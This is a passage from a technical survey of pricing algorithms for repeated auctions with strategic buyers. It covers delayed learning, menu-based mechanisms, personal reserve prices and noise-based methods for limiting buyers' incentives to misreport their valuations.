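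This follows because all the surplus the buyer could get from D rounds ahead onwards is worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) = T_γ·γ^D to it now. Since γ = 1 − 1/T_γ, γ^D is at most e^(−D/T_γ), which for this D is at most ε/T_γ. The total is therefore at most ε, so it cannot make up for a larger sacrifice.

For a buyer with a horizon of 100 rounds and ε = 0.01, D is 100 · log(10,000) = 921.03, rounded up to 922. With a horizon of 10 rounds, it is 70. A delay of 922 rounds hardly matters in a game of a million rounds, but in a game of 1,000 it leaves the seller 78 rounds to use anything it has learned.

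The buyer may still tell small lies in every round, refusing a price up to ε below its valuation or accepting one up to ε above it. Its answers are those of a truthful buyer whose valuation moves around within ε of the real one. The learning algorithm therefore has to tolerate small errors that an opponent chooses. Ordinary binary search does not, because if the buyer falsely refuses a price just below its valuation, the search discards the half of the range that contains the valuation.

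Haghtalab and colleagues' version, BatchedBinarySearch, keeps a margin of a quarter of the current range. Suppose the buyer's valuation is 0.8. The buyer accepts the first test price of 0.5, and the seller concludes only that the valuation is at least 0.25. The buyer then accepts 0.625, which raises the lower limit to 0.4375, and 0.71875, which raises it to about 0.58. Each test shrinks the range to three quarters of its width instead of half.

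After each test, the seller waits T_γ·log(T_γ/ε) rounds before using the buyer's answer, where ε is the current margin. During the wait, it posts a price safely below the lower limit from earlier tests, and the buyer accepts. Later waits are longer because the seller has to deter smaller lies, but the seller loses less revenue per round because the safe price is closer to the valuation. When T_γ is 100 rounds, the first wait lasts about 600 rounds, and the seller needs 12 tests and about 9,100 rounds to find the valuation to within 0.04.

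The total regret is O(log T + T_γ log T_γ). There are about log T tests, and each adds at most 1 to the regret. The waits add a constant times T_γ log T_γ in total, because the loss per round shrinks geometrically. PRRFES has regret of O(T_γ log T_γ log log T), so for patient buyers the new bound is better by a factor of log log T. But this factor is only about 4 in a game of a million rounds (with base-2 logarithms), and the constants omitted from both bounds could easily outweigh it.

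Posting a safe price during the wait is an example of batching, in which the seller fixes a block of prices before looking at the answers. A cruder way to delay feedback is to run D separate copies of the learning algorithm and use each one to set the price in every D-th round. No copy then reacts to an answer for D rounds, but every copy has to learn the same thing from the beginning, so regret can rise by a factor of D. With batching, the delay often adds to regret instead of multiplying it, because the seller can earn money during the wait instead of repeating the same experiment.

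When valuations vary, the seller divides the range of prices into a grid, with about 16 prices for a million rounds, and offers each in turn. It drops a price once the data show that another earns more, after allowing for chance and small lies. With a delay of D rounds, the seller keeps offering a bad price for a while after the evidence against it is complete. But if m prices remain, each gets only about D/m of those extra rounds. Summed over all K prices in the grid, the delay costs about D·log K.

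The resulting regret is Õ(√T + T_γ). Kleinberg and Leighton's bound for truthful buyers was already of order √T, so the buyer's patience adds only T_γ, apart from logarithmic factors. Mohri and Muñoz Medina had earlier obtained O(√T + T^(1/4)·T_γ) for a weaker class of strategic buyers. With T = 1,000,000 and T_γ = 100, Haghtalab and colleagues' expression comes to 1,100 without constants and logarithms, compared with about 5,800 for the best version of Phased. Their result requires smooth demand and a revenue curve with a single rounded peak.

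The table lists bounds on strategic regret for one buyer facing posted prices. The last row combines the lower bound of Amin and colleagues with the unavoidable loss against truthful buyers.

| Algorithm | Source | Valuation | Strategic regret | What the seller must know | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Amin and colleagues | Fixed | O(T_γ√T) | T | None |
| Monotone, tuned steps | Mohri and Muñoz Medina | Fixed | O(√(T_γ·T) + √T) | T and γ | None |
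| Fast search with penalties | Mohri and Muñoz Medina | Fixed | O(T_γ log T log log T) | T and an upper limit on γ | γ above 1/2 |
| PRRFES | Drutsa | Fixed | Θ(log log T) for a fixed γ | An upper limit on γ | None |
| PRRFES without price cuts | Drutsa | Fixed | Θ(log log T) for a fixed γ | γ | γ above 0.618; fails with truthful buyers |
| BatchedBinarySearch | Haghtalab and colleagues | Fixed | O(log T + T_γ log T_γ) | T and an upper limit on γ | None |
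| Phased | Amin and colleagues | Varying | Õ(T^α + T_γ^(1/α)) | A finite list of prices | Smooth demand |
| Elimination with delay | Haghtalab and colleagues | Varying | Õ(√T + T_γ) | T, an upper limit on γ, and how steep demand can be | Smooth demand, single revenue peak |
| Any algorithm | – | Fixed | Ω(T_γ + log log T) | – | – |

### Patient buyers and buyers of unknown patience

Every bound for posted prices must contain T_γ in some form, so the seller's difficulty depends on how patient real buyers are. An advertiser may lose interest once its campaign ends, but the intermediaries that Nedelec and colleagues describe keep bidding for other clients.

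When rounds are frequent, even ordinary patience produces a horizon of very many rounds. Suppose an intermediary meets the same seller a million times a day and values a gain tomorrow at 99% of its value today. Its horizon is about 100 days, or nearly 100 million rounds. Under the formula for D, limiting lies to 0.01 per round requires a delay of about 2.3 billion rounds, or more than six years. If the intermediary valued tomorrow's gain at only half of today's, the delay would still be 27 days.

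Discounting can also represent the chance that the relationship ends, as Vanunts and Drutsa (2018) note in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*. A buyer who may leave at any moment behaves impatiently even if it values money equally at all dates. Under this interpretation, slow learning would therefore suit markets with high turnover and work poorly with a seller's most loyal customers.

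The seller may also not know γ. If it overestimates the buyer's patience, it wastes rounds on penalties or delays, and if it underestimates that patience, it can lose its protection. For example, a penalty of 29 rounds is long enough if γ = 0.9. But if γ is actually 0.95, γ^29 is about 0.23, far above the limit of 0.05 in the condition on lies, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Haghtalab and colleagues deal with this by running about log T copies of the search side by side. The first copy acts every second round, the second every fourth, the third every eighth, and so on. Buyers may deceive the fast copies, but for a buyer with a horizon of 100 rounds and lies of at most 0.01, the tenth copy, which acts every 1,024 rounds, is slow enough to be reliable. The seller does not know which copies are reliable, so it compares the range each one keeps for the valuation. It starts with the slowest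 copy and adds faster ones as long as all their ranges overlap. It then sets a price within the overlap, which always lies inside the range of the fastest reliable copy. Regret rises to Õ(log T·(T_γ + log T)) for a fixed valuation and stays at Õ(√T + T_γ) for varying ones.

*Dynamic Service Fee Pricing under Strategic Behavior* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2024) gives a simpler way to avoid needing to know γ. A platform, such as a ride-hailing service, adds its own fee to the price of each transaction. It re-estimates demand only at the end of episodes that double in length, about 20 times in a million rounds, and uses only the data from the latest episode. A buyer gains from lying only near the end of an episode, and as episodes grow, those rounds make up a shrinking share of the data. The buyer's discount factor may change over time if it stays below a fixed limit under 1. Regret is of order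 √T, plus a term that grows with log T and the square of the buyer's horizon. If supply fluctuates randomly, regret is only about log T, because the platform can learn from those fluctuations how buyers respond to different prices. These results assume that supply and demand curves are straight lines with normally distributed noise.

An upper limit on γ may not exist. Most of the theory assumes the buyer discounts by the same factor in every round, but Drutsa considers a buyer whose weight on round t is 1/(t(t + 1)). Such a buyer becomes more patient as the game goes on. To deter a lie, the seller would need more than 100 penalty rounds at round 10 and more than 10,000 at round 100, so no fixed number of penalty rounds is enough.

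### Changing demand and impatient sellers

The algorithms also assume that the valuation, or the distribution it comes from, stays the same. A slow seller adapts poorly when demand shifts because it sets prices using old answers. PRRFES also never goes below an accepted price. If the valuation drops from 0.8 to 0.6 after the seller has settled just under 0.8, the buyer will refuse every later offer. Monotone can lower its price after such a drop, but it can't raise it again if the valuation recovers.

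Some learning algorithms can handle rewards that change arbitrarily, and versions of them tolerate delayed feedback. Haghtalab and colleagues say it is unclear how to make these algorithms withstand small lies as well, and they leave the question open. They also doubt that a buyer whose valuations followed no pattern would have much reason to plan for the long term.

Slow learning also requires a patient seller. If the seller discounted at γ = 0.99 too, revenue after a delay of 922 rounds would make up less than 0.01% of the game's total value to it. Vanunts and Drutsa work out the best pricing rule when both sides discount and the seller knows the distribution of valuations. If both are equally patient, a constant price is optimal and learning adds nothing, in line with the No Learning Theorem. If the seller is more patient, changing prices in response to the buyer's answers can earn more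 than any constant price. The best rule then depends on the distribution and both discount factors, and they have to compute it numerically. Some of the optimal rules they find are not consistent.

If the seller is less patient than the buyer, it should offer a "big deal" instead of learning: the buyer pays for all the goods in the first round or never gets any. Suppose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the game never ends, and the discount factors are 0.9 for the buyer and 0.8 for the seller. A constant price of 0.5 is worth 1.25 to the seller on average. But the whole stream of goods is worth ten times the buyer's valuation, so the seller can ask for 5 at the start. Half of all buyers accept, and the seller gets 2.5 on average, twice as much. The buyer must have the money at the start and trust the seller to deliver for the rest of the game.

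## Offering menus instead of single prices

All the algorithms so far learn from the buyer's yes or no to a price. If the buyer could have any of K valuations, the seller needs about log₂ K answers to find the right one, even when the buyer is honest. For a thousand valuations, that is about ten answers. Han, Albert and Xu (2023), in *Learning in Online Principal-Agent Interactions*, point out that shops often offer a menu instead, such as bundles or different prices for different quantities. A customer's choice from a well-designed menu can reveal their valuation in one round.

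### What a choice among quantities reveals

Suppose the seller lets the buyer choose any amount a between 0 and 1 and charges a²/2 for it. The amount can be a share of a divisible good, a level of service or the probability of getting the whole unit. A myopic buyer with valuation v maximises v·a − a²/2. The marginal price at a is a, so the buyer chooses a = v. A buyer with a valuation of 0.9 takes 0.9 of the unit and pays 0.405, and the seller can charge 0.9 from the second round on. Any strictly convex payment rule also works, because the valuation equals the slope of the rule at the chosen point.

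The amounts have to vary as well as the prices. If the menu listed several prices for the same unit, every buyer would pick the lowest and reveal nothing.

Against a myopic buyer, the seller loses at most 0.5 with this menu, however long the game lasts, whereas with posted prices the loss must grow as log log T. But a strategic buyer can easily exploit the menu. If the seller charges the revealed valuation in every later round of a long game, the buyer does best to take γ/(1−γ) less than its valuation in the first round. With a valuation of 0.9 and γ = 0.2, the buyer takes 0.65 instead of 0.9. At the same valuation, once γ is above about 0.47, the buyer takes nothing in the first round and gets every later unit free.

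### Zuo's two-item menu

Zuo combines a much smaller menu with slow learning. The seller keeps a candidate interval from v̲ to v̄ that should contain the valuation. Write δ for its width and m for its midpoint. The buyer chooses between two options:

low option: 1 − δ units for (1 − δ)·v̲

high option: 1 unit for v̲ + δ²/2

The low option costs v̲ per unit, which the buyer can afford if its valuation is in the interval. The high option adds δ units for an extra δ·m, or m per unit. The menu thus amounts to selling most of the good at a safe price and offering the rest at the midpoint price. The buyer's surplus from the high option minus its surplus from the low one is

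(v − v̲ − δ²/2) − (1 − δ)(v − v̲) = δ·(v − m),

so a myopic buyer takes the high option exactly when its valuation is above the midpoint.

To make lying expensive, the seller repeats the same menu for a phase of D rounds, where

D = ⌈log(1 + 1/(ρδ²)) / log(1/γ)⌉

and ρ is a small constant. The first choice decides which part of the interval the seller keeps. If the buyer switches to the other option during the phase, the seller ends all trade for the rest of the game. Without this rule, the buyer could lie once and take the better option in the remaining rounds of the phase. With it, the buyer has to keep choosing the worse option until the phase ends.

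A buyer whose valuation is close to the midpoint loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong option, so no phase of reasonable length would deter it from doing so. The seller therefore lets the two possible new intervals overlap. It keeps valuations from v̲ to m + δ/8 after the low choice, and from m − δ/8 to v̄ after the high choice. A valuation within δ/8 of the midpoint lies in both intervals, so the seller keeps it whichever option the buyer chooses. The new interval is at most five-eighths as wide as the old one, compared with half in ordinary binary search.

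### An example with a valuation of 0.9

The interval starts as 0 to 1, so δ is 1 and the low option gives the buyer nothing and charges nothing. The first menu is therefore a single price of 0.5. A buyer with a valuation of 0.9 accepts, and the seller keeps the interval from 0.375 to 1.

In the second phase δ is 0.625 and the midpoint is 0.6875. The buyer can have 0.375 units for 0.141, which gives it a surplus of 0.197, or one unit for 0.570, which gives it 0.330. The second surplus is larger by 0.133, which matches δ(v − m) = 0.625 × 0.2125. The buyer therefore takes the whole unit again, and the interval shrinks to between 0.609 and 1.

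The table continues the example for two more phases. The phase lengths are for γ = 0.9 and ρ = 1/8. This value of ρ is small enough because a lie can never gain the buyer more than 1 per round.

| Phase | Interval | Low option | High option | Buyer's gain per round from choosing high | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | Nothing for 0 | 1 unit for 0.500 | 0.400 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.375 to 1 | 0.375 units for 0.141 | 1 unit for 0.570 | 0.133 | 30 |
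| 3 | 0.609 to 1 | 0.609 units for 0.371 | 1 unit for 0.686 | 0.037 | 38 |
| 4 | 0.756 to 1 | 0.756 units for 0.571 | 1 unit for 0.786 | 0.005 | 47 |

A buyer that pretends to have a low valuation in the second phase gives up 0.133 in each of 30 rounds, or 1.27 in total after discounting. The lie affects prices only after those 30 rounds, when even free units forever would be worth only 0.38 to the buyer. In the fourth phase, the buyer gains so little from the high option that it might well choose the low one. That would do no lasting harm, because the new interval would run from 0.756 to 0.908 and still contain 0.9.

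### Why the loss stops growing with T

In any round, the seller's loss is at most about 2δ. The valuation cannot exceed v̲ + δ, and even the low option brings in at least v̲ − δ. The phases get longer as the interval narrows, because smaller lies are harder to deter, but their length grows only in proportion to T_γ·(1 + log(1/δ)). The loss per round shrinks much faster than that. After k phases δ is at most (5/8)^k, so the total regret is at most a constant times

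T_γ · Σ_k (5/8)^k · (1 + k·log(8/5)).

This sum stays below 5 for any number of phases, so regret is O(T_γ). This rate matches the lower bound from the trade-off between lost sales and information rents.

Posted prices cannot match this when T is large, because a refusal loses the seller a whole sale, even if the seller knows the valuation to within 0.01. With the menu, the seller withholds only 0.01 of a unit at that stage. For a fixed γ, regret under a menu stays below a bound that does not depend on T. In practice this is only a little better than log log T, but Zuo's bound is also smaller than the best earlier bounds by a factor of log T_γ, which matters more when buyers are patient.

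In the example, a buyer who takes the better option in every phase costs the seller about 59 of a possible 900 over 1,000 rounds, and a longer game would add very little to this loss. A buyer who used its leeway near the midpoints could cost the seller more. For instance, choosing the low option in the fourth phase would add about 10 to that phase's loss.

### Learning algorithms as direct mechanisms

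Economists usually study this problem with direct mechanisms, in which the buyer reports a valuation at the start and the seller has already committed to a list of amounts and payments for each possible report. The mechanism must be incentive compatible, and the buyer must prefer staying to leaving in every round. With a learning algorithm, the buyer never reports a valuation, but Zuo proves that the two approaches are equally powerful for a single buyer with a fixed valuation.

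The conversion already used to prove the lower bound for posted prices also works for menus, and it gives one direction. The amounts and payments that each buyer would end up with under the algorithm form an incentive-compatible direct mechanism.

The other direction is harder because a direct mechanism can charge two buyers different prices for the same amount in the same round, while a menu has only one price for each amount. Suppose there are two rounds, the discount factor is 0.9, and the valuation is either 0.6 or 0.9. A direct mechanism might offer these terms:

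| Reported valuation | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 unit for 0.40 | Nothing |
| 0.9 | 1 unit for 0.50 | 1 unit for 0.60 |

Zuo's conversion charges everyone the lowest price, 0.40, in the first round and moves the remaining 0.10 to the second. Because the buyer discounts, the deferred amount becomes 0.10/0.9, or about 0.11, and the second price rises to 0.71. The seller can post 0.40 and then 0.71 without asking for a report. The buyer with a valuation of 0.6 buys once, the other buys twice, and both have the same discounted surplus as before. In a longer game, the seller repeats this round by round and sorts buyers into branches by the amounts they choose.

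Incentive compatibility ensures that the high buyer will still pay in the second round. It could have reported 0.6, bought the first unit for 0.40 and left. It preferred to pay 0.10 more and stay, so the second round must be worth at least 0.10 to it. The seller, who does not discount, gains slightly because its revenue from this buyer rises from 1.10 to 1.11. An optimal direct mechanism would already have deferred the payment, so the gain does not mean that menus are more powerful than reports.

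The theorem also shows that the menu's advantage over posted prices comes from being able to sell part of a unit. Posted-price algorithms are equivalent to direct mechanisms that deliver either a whole unit or nothing in each round, so asking the buyer for its valuation would not help a seller who can only sell whole units.

### Why the buyer must be free to leave

The seller profits from deferring payments whenever the buyer is less patient. If the buyer could not leave, the seller could exploit this without limit, as in the earlier loan example, and no lower bound on regret would hold.

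The right to leave prevents this. Zuo shows that when the buyer can leave, its total payments, without discounting, never exceed its valuation v times the amount it receives, so the seller cannot earn more than v per round on average.

Krasikov, Lamba and Mettral (2020), in *Implications of unequal discounting in dynamic contracting*, use the same condition for a small firm that gets capital from a large, more patient supplier. Only the firm observes its productivity, which switches between high and low over time, but the supplier knows how likely each switch is. When productivity is low, the supplier provides less capital than is efficient, so that a productive firm has less reason to pretend to be unproductive. Each period of high productivity resets this shortfall, but it never disappears, whereas it eventually would if the firm were as patient as the supplier.

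Whether the supplier benefits from the firm's impatience depends on how long the firm's private information lasts. If the firm's productivity rarely changes, the supplier prefers a myopic firm, because a patient one would demand a large information rent. If productivity changes often, the supplier prefers a patient firm, which will pay more up front for later profits. A buyer whose valuation never changes is an extreme case of the first kind, which is consistent with a regret bound that rises with the buyer's patience.

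### What the menu requires

The two-item menu depends on the buyer's valuation staying fixed. A buyer whose valuation moved from 0.65 to 0.75 during the second phase would have an honest reason to switch options, and the seller would respond by ending all trade. A software error on the buyer's side would have the same result. The seller would also lose all revenue from a customer it knows is willing to pay.

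The threat to end trade therefore needs strong commitment from the seller. Sellers already find it hard to hold a price after a buyer refuses it, and the menu rule would require them to refuse every later sale at any price. If buyers expect the seller to relent, they can switch options during a phase and the protection fails.

*Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* (Doval and Skreta, 2019) finds that posting a price in each period is optimal for a seller of one durable item who can commit only to the current period's offer, even if the seller may use any mechanism. The buyer in this model has one of two valuations and buys only once, so the result does not contradict Zuo's. But it suggests that menus have an advantage only in repeated sales by a seller who can commit to future offers and does not know the distribution of valuations.

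The seller also has to know the buyer's patience. Suppose it plans for γ = 0.9, but a buyer with a valuation of 0.9 has γ = 0.99. Refusing the first price of 0.5 for 21 rounds costs this buyer about 7.6. The seller then keeps the interval from 0 to 0.625 and offers a whole unit for 0.195, where an honest buyer would have paid 0.570. The buyer recovers its loss within the 30 rounds of the second phase and never has to pay more than 0.625 afterwards. Haghtalab and colleagues can handle an unknown γ in posted pricing by running searches at different speeds, but Zuo's algorithm must be given γ from the start.

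The good must also be divisible, or the buyer must accept a lottery. An advertiser cannot use 0.375 of an advertising slot, but it could pay 0.141 for a 37.5% chance of getting the slot, owed even if it lost the draw. A more familiar alternative is to vary the level of service, as online marketplaces already do with cheaper tiers. However, the calculation assumes that 0.375 of the good is worth 0.375 of the buyer's full valuation. If the first part of a delivery is worth more to the buyer than the last, a buyer with a high valuation may choose the low option without meaning to deceive, and the seller will wrongly infer a low valuation.

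The proofs cover only one buyer. For several bidders with fixed valuations, Drutsa's reserve-price algorithm has regret of order log log T, but nobody has shown that menus can remove that term when bidders compete. Zuo also leaves open whether learning algorithms and direct mechanisms remain equivalent with more than one buyer.

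## Many buyers: limiting each buyer's influence on future prices

Slow learning and two-item menus protect a seller from a returning buyer only if that buyer discounts the future. A seller with many buyers can also limit how much each buyer's bids affect the prices that buyer will face later. Buyers lie to lower those prices, so a buyer whose bids cannot change them has no reason to lie. The seller can remove this influence by setting each buyer's price using only other buyers' bids, or weaken it until a buyer would lose more by lying than they would gain.

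### Setting each reserve from the other bidders' bids

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, study repeated second-price auctions with the same n bidders in every round. Each bidder draws a new valuation for every item from a distribution F that the seller does not know. The bidders care only about their average surplus per round, so they are fully patient, and delaying the benefit of a lie would not deter them from lying.

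A single reserve price learned from everyone's bids fails against strategic bidders. Suppose two bidders have valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both bid honestly, the reserve settles at 0.5 and the seller earns 0.417 per round. If one of them instead bids 0.378 whenever its valuation is between 0.378 and 0.667, the reserve falls to 0.378, this bidder's surplus rises from 0.083 to 0.109 per round, and the seller's revenue falls to 0.383. The seller would have earned 0.333 with no reserve, so one bidder's false bids remove about 40% of the revenue the reserve added.

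Bidders can also profit from small lies. To lower the reserve by a small amount x, a bidder has to misreport only valuations within about x of it. The share of valuations in that range is of order x, and each lost item costs the bidder at most about x, so the total cost is of order x². But the lower reserve saves the bidder x every time it wins at the reserve, and for small x this saving is larger than the cost.

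Kanoria and Nazerzadeh propose an auction with two rules. Each bidder i gets a personal reserve, which the seller computes from the other bidders' recent bids alone:

r_i = the price r that maximises r · (share of the others' bids that are at least r).

Only the highest bidder can win. If the highest bid is below that bidder's own reserve, the item stays unsold, even if another bidder has met theirs. A winner pays the larger of its reserve and the second-highest bid.

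The second rule keeps bidders from trying to price each other out. Without it, the seller would remove everyone who bids below their reserve and then sell to the highest remaining bidder. In the two-bidder example, one bidder could then bid 1 whenever its valuation is above 0.5, which would raise the other's reserve to 1 and shut that rival out of every auction. The overbidder would buy at its own reserve of 0.5 without competition, and its surplus would rise from 1/12 to 1/8. When only the highest bidder can win, shutting out a rival brings no benefit, because an item that the rival fails to buy goes unsold.

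Under both rules, honest bidding is a best choice after any history if the other bidders are honest from then on. If the seller uses bids from at least C·log(1/ε)/ε² past rounds, where C is a constant, revenue is within a fraction ε of what the best auction would earn if the seller knew F. For a shortfall of 5% (ε = 0.05), this is about 1,200·C rounds. The result requires F to have a monotone hazard rate, which rules out heavy tails but allows uniform, normal and exponential distributions. For a wider class of distributions, the number of rounds grows with 1/ε³. Over T rounds, the total loss is about √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

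This is consistent with the lower bound for a fully patient buyer, which applies to a seller with one buyer and no other source of information. Here the other bidders provide the information. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh used competition in this way in an earlier paper of the same title, first presented in 2014, where each bidder's valuation stays fixed. The seller in that paper does not know whether demand is low or high. It starts with the reserve suited to low demand and raises it after seeing high bids. A bidder with a high valuation could bid low to try to delay the increase, but if demand is high, another bidder will very probably trigger it soon anyway.

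A bidder whose valuation is below their personal reserve loses nothing by bidding a different amount that also loses, and the seller uses these bids to set everyone else's reserves. The seller can give such bidders a reason to care what they bid by setting all reserves to zero in a small, secret share of rounds, so that any bid might win.

The seller could earn even more by charging entrance fees. Two bidders with valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1 each expect a surplus of 1/6 from an auction without a reserve. If the seller charges each of them 1/6 before they learn their valuations for the item, it earns 1/3 from the auction and 1/3 from the fees, for a total of 2/3, which is all the trade can produce. A seller who does not know F can estimate each bidder's fee from the others' bids in the first N rounds. If a bidder refuses to pay, the seller enters that bidder's old bids in the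 auction anyway, so rivals gain little by inflating the fee. The shortfall per auction and the possible gain from lying are both of order √(log N / N). Kanoria and Nazerzadeh acknowledge that advertising markets do not use such up-front payments.

### Random prices that make large lies costly

Pricing from others' bids requires bidders with similar valuations, an assumption Huang and colleagues do not make. In their basic model, one bidder comes each day, possibly a different one each time, and valuations can follow any pattern. The seller uses every bid but tries to keep each one close to the bidder's true valuation, since small lies cost the seller little revenue. To do this, it must make large lies expensive for the bidder today and limit what the bidder can gain later from any lie.

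Random prices make large lies expensive. Suppose that with probability ε the seller ignores what it has learned and draws the price evenly from between 0 and 1, after the bid is in. A buyer with valuation v who bids v − δ loses something only if the price falls between the two. It then misses a purchase that would have given it a surplus of v − p, which is anywhere from 0 to δ. The expected loss is

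ε · ∫₀^δ x dx = εδ²/2.

Overbidding by δ costs the same, because the buyer may have to pay more than its valuation. If no lie can raise the buyer's future surplus by more than G, a rational buyer therefore never lies by more than

δ = √(2G/ε).

With random prices in 5% of rounds and a possible gain from lying of 0.0001, buyers lie by less than about 0.06. If the possible gain is 0.01, the limit rises to 0.63, which is almost no protection. Random prices work only if the seller also keeps the possible gain very small, and they cost the seller up to ε of revenue per round.

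Huang and colleagues use a version in which all prices are multiples of a small number α and the seller posts a random one with probability α. A lie of more than 2α then costs the buyer at least α³/2.

### Noise that hides a single bid

To limit the gain, Huang and colleagues borrow from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's entry hardly changes the probability of any result. Formally, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one entry, and any set S of possible outputs,

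Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^η · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + κ,

where η and κ are small numbers. The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise.

The seller keeps a running total of what each price would have earned so far, adds noise to the totals, and posts the price with the highest noisy total. The first day's bid is part of all T daily totals, so adding noise to each total separately would take a lot of noise. The seller instead groups the days into blocks and adds noise to each block's sum. The total for day 14, for example, is the sum of three blocks: days 1 to 8, 9 to 12, and 13 to 14. In a game of 1,000 days, each bid enters only about ten blocks, and each total uses only about ten. This technique, called tree aggregation, reduces the required noise from the order of √T/η to the order of 1/η, ignoring logarithmic factors.

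The definition covers only records that differ in a single entry, so it does not guarantee that one bid has little effect on later prices. If a bidder bids 0.5 today instead of 0.9, tomorrow's price may change a little, which may change tomorrow's bid, and so on. The two records can then differ in every later entry.

The proof avoids this problem by applying the privacy guarantee to the noisy blocks as they stand at the end of today. The two records still differ in only one bid then, because no one has reacted yet. Other bidders do not see today's bid, so it can affect later prices and bids only through those blocks and the bidder's own plan. Further processing cannot weaken a privacy guarantee, so for any plan the bidder might follow from tomorrow on, its expected surplus is almost the same after either bid. The highest expected surplus it can get from any plan is therefore almost the same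 too.

This argument requires that bidders not see the bids or results of rounds they sit out. If a bidder participates on at most τ days, misreporting its valuation can raise its future surplus by less than 2ητ. Setting η = α³/(4τ) makes this gain no larger than what the bidder loses by misreporting by more than 2α, so every bid stays within 2α of the valuation.

The seller's regret relative to the best fixed price on the true valuations is then of order αT, provided T is at least about τ/α⁴. Choosing the smallest such α gives a regret of about τ^(1/4) · T^(3/4), hence the paper's Õ(T^(3/4)). The bound is useful only if τ is a vanishing share of T, which Huang and colleagues call a large market. If the same bidder comes in a tenth of all rounds, the bound grows in proportion to T. If the bidders are impatient, the horizon 1/(1−γ) can replace τ in the bound. The lower bound for a patient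 buyer who comes every day shows that the seller needs either a large market or impatient bidders. Huang and colleagues obtain the same rate for posted prices, where the seller sees only a yes or a no.

In practice the noise requires enormous amounts of data. For α = 0.1 and bidders who come at most 100 times, η is 0.0000025. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the condition on T requires a million rounds. But the paper's formula then gives the noise in each block's count of bids a standard deviation of several hundred million, which would make a record of a million bids useless.

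In an auction with several bidders, a bidder can also influence future prices through its rivals. Its bid can decide whether a rival wins today, and the rival's later bids may depend on that. Huang and colleagues therefore also add noise to the choice of winners, so that what all the other bidders receive reveals little about any one bidder's bid. This works only for very large auctions. With n bidders and m copies of the good in each round, m has to be at least about √n/α³. For α = 0.1 and fewer copies than bidders, that means more than a million bidders per round, even ignoring constant factors.

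### Learning from secretly chosen rounds

Huh and Kandasamy replace the noise with a simpler device, the Sparse Update Mechanism. After each bid, the seller makes a private random draw. With a small probability ρ, it passes the bid to its learning algorithm, and otherwise it ignores the bid when setting future prices. The seller also posts a random price with probability ε, as before. The learning algorithm can be any standard no-regret algorithm for choosing among a fixed list of pricing rules.

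The buyer knows ρ but not the result of the coin toss. Suppose it considers replacing a false bid with an honest one. If the coin comes up tails, neither bid affects later prices. The buyer can then continue exactly as it would have after lying, so honesty costs it nothing later. If the coin comes up heads, its future surplus changes by at most 2γ/(1−γ), measured from the current round. The expected gain from a lie is therefore at most

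G = 2ργ/(1−γ).

Huh and Kandasamy set

ρ = (1−γ)ε³/(2048γ),

or 1 if that is smaller, where γ is now an upper limit on the buyers' discount factors. This makes G at most ε³/1024 and keeps every bid within ε/4 of the valuation.

That conclusion holds in every Nash equilibrium, so the seller need not rely on buyers reaching a favourable one. Honest bidding is one equilibrium under Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's personal reserves, but there may be others. Huh and Kandasamy also point out that earlier guarantees, including the one based on differential privacy, apply to buyers who each maximise their own surplus, and that it is unclear whether these guarantees hold in every equilibrium.

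With a standard learning algorithm, strategic regret at the worst equilibrium is at most of order

(1/ε + ε^(−5/2) · √(γ/(1−γ))) · √(T log(T/ε)) + εT.

For a fixed ε, the first part becomes negligible per round as T grows, but the last term does not, so the seller loses revenue of order ε in every round. The seller could use a smaller ε for longer games. Setting ε to about T^(−1/7) balances the two parts and gives a regret of roughly T^(6/7), but the computation then takes too long.

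The coin also has to come up heads very rarely. Under the formula, a seller with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 learns from about one bid in 18 million. The factor 2,048 comes from a worst-case proof, so a real seller could probably learn from more bids, but the mechanism suits markets with a very large number of sales.

### Prices that depend on a description of the item

An advertising exchange sells a different item each time. In contextual pricing, the seller learns a rule that turns the description of each item, or context, into a price. Huh and Kandasamy use rules of the form

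price = w · x + a, or zero if that is negative,

where x is a list of numbers describing the item, w gives a weight to each number, and a is a constant. They compare the seller's revenue with that of the best single rule of this form.

Finding a good rule is hard even when every bid is honest. Huh and Kandasamy prove that no efficient algorithm restricted to such rules can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T and only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. The proof starts from the known hard problem of telling whether some flat boundary correctly separates at least 7/8 of a set of labelled points or none gets more than 5/8 right. It turns each point into an item and its label into a slight shift in the distribution of valuations, so a seller who priced well would solve the separation problem. This hardness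 result is why the εT term is hard to remove. The running time is polynomial for any fixed ε, but the exponent grows with 1/ε².

The problem becomes easier if the context exactly determines the buyer's valuation. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2014), in *Repeated Contextual Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, assume that the valuation in round t is w\* · x_t for fixed but unknown weights w\*. Their algorithm, LEAP, posts random prices for the first T^(2/3) rounds and estimates the weights from which prices the buyer accepts. In the remaining rounds, it posts the estimated valuation minus a small safety margin.

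If the price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a truthful buyer with a valuation of 0.7 accepts with probability 0.7. The seller can therefore count each acceptance as 1 and each refusal as 0 to get a noisy but unbiased estimate of the valuation without seeing any bids. The random prices also discourage lying, because most of them are far enough from the valuation that a wrong answer would cost the buyer a lot.

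A buyer who discounts can then afford only a limited number of lies. In a game of a million rounds, 10,000 are learning rounds. By the paper's formula, a buyer with γ = 0.9 tells at most about 180 lies in them, with a probability of 99%. For γ = 0.99 the limit is about 1,900. The error in the estimated weights grows only with the share of false answers, so total regret is

O(T^(2/3) · √(log T / log(1/γ))).

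Amin and colleagues apply the same method to the highest valuation in each round of a second-price auction with K buyers, and regret rises by a factor of √K.

LEAP keeps exploration separate from everything the buyer does, which increases regret. Nedelec and colleagues describe a related problem, in which bidders know what a click is worth to them and the seller has to learn how often each advertisement gets clicked. If the auction is deterministic and must make honest bidding optimal whatever clicks occur, it must ignore the bids when assigning any round whose result affects later ones. Regret then grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary bandit algorithms. A randomised auction can achieve √T regret when the seller wants the items to go where they are worth most.

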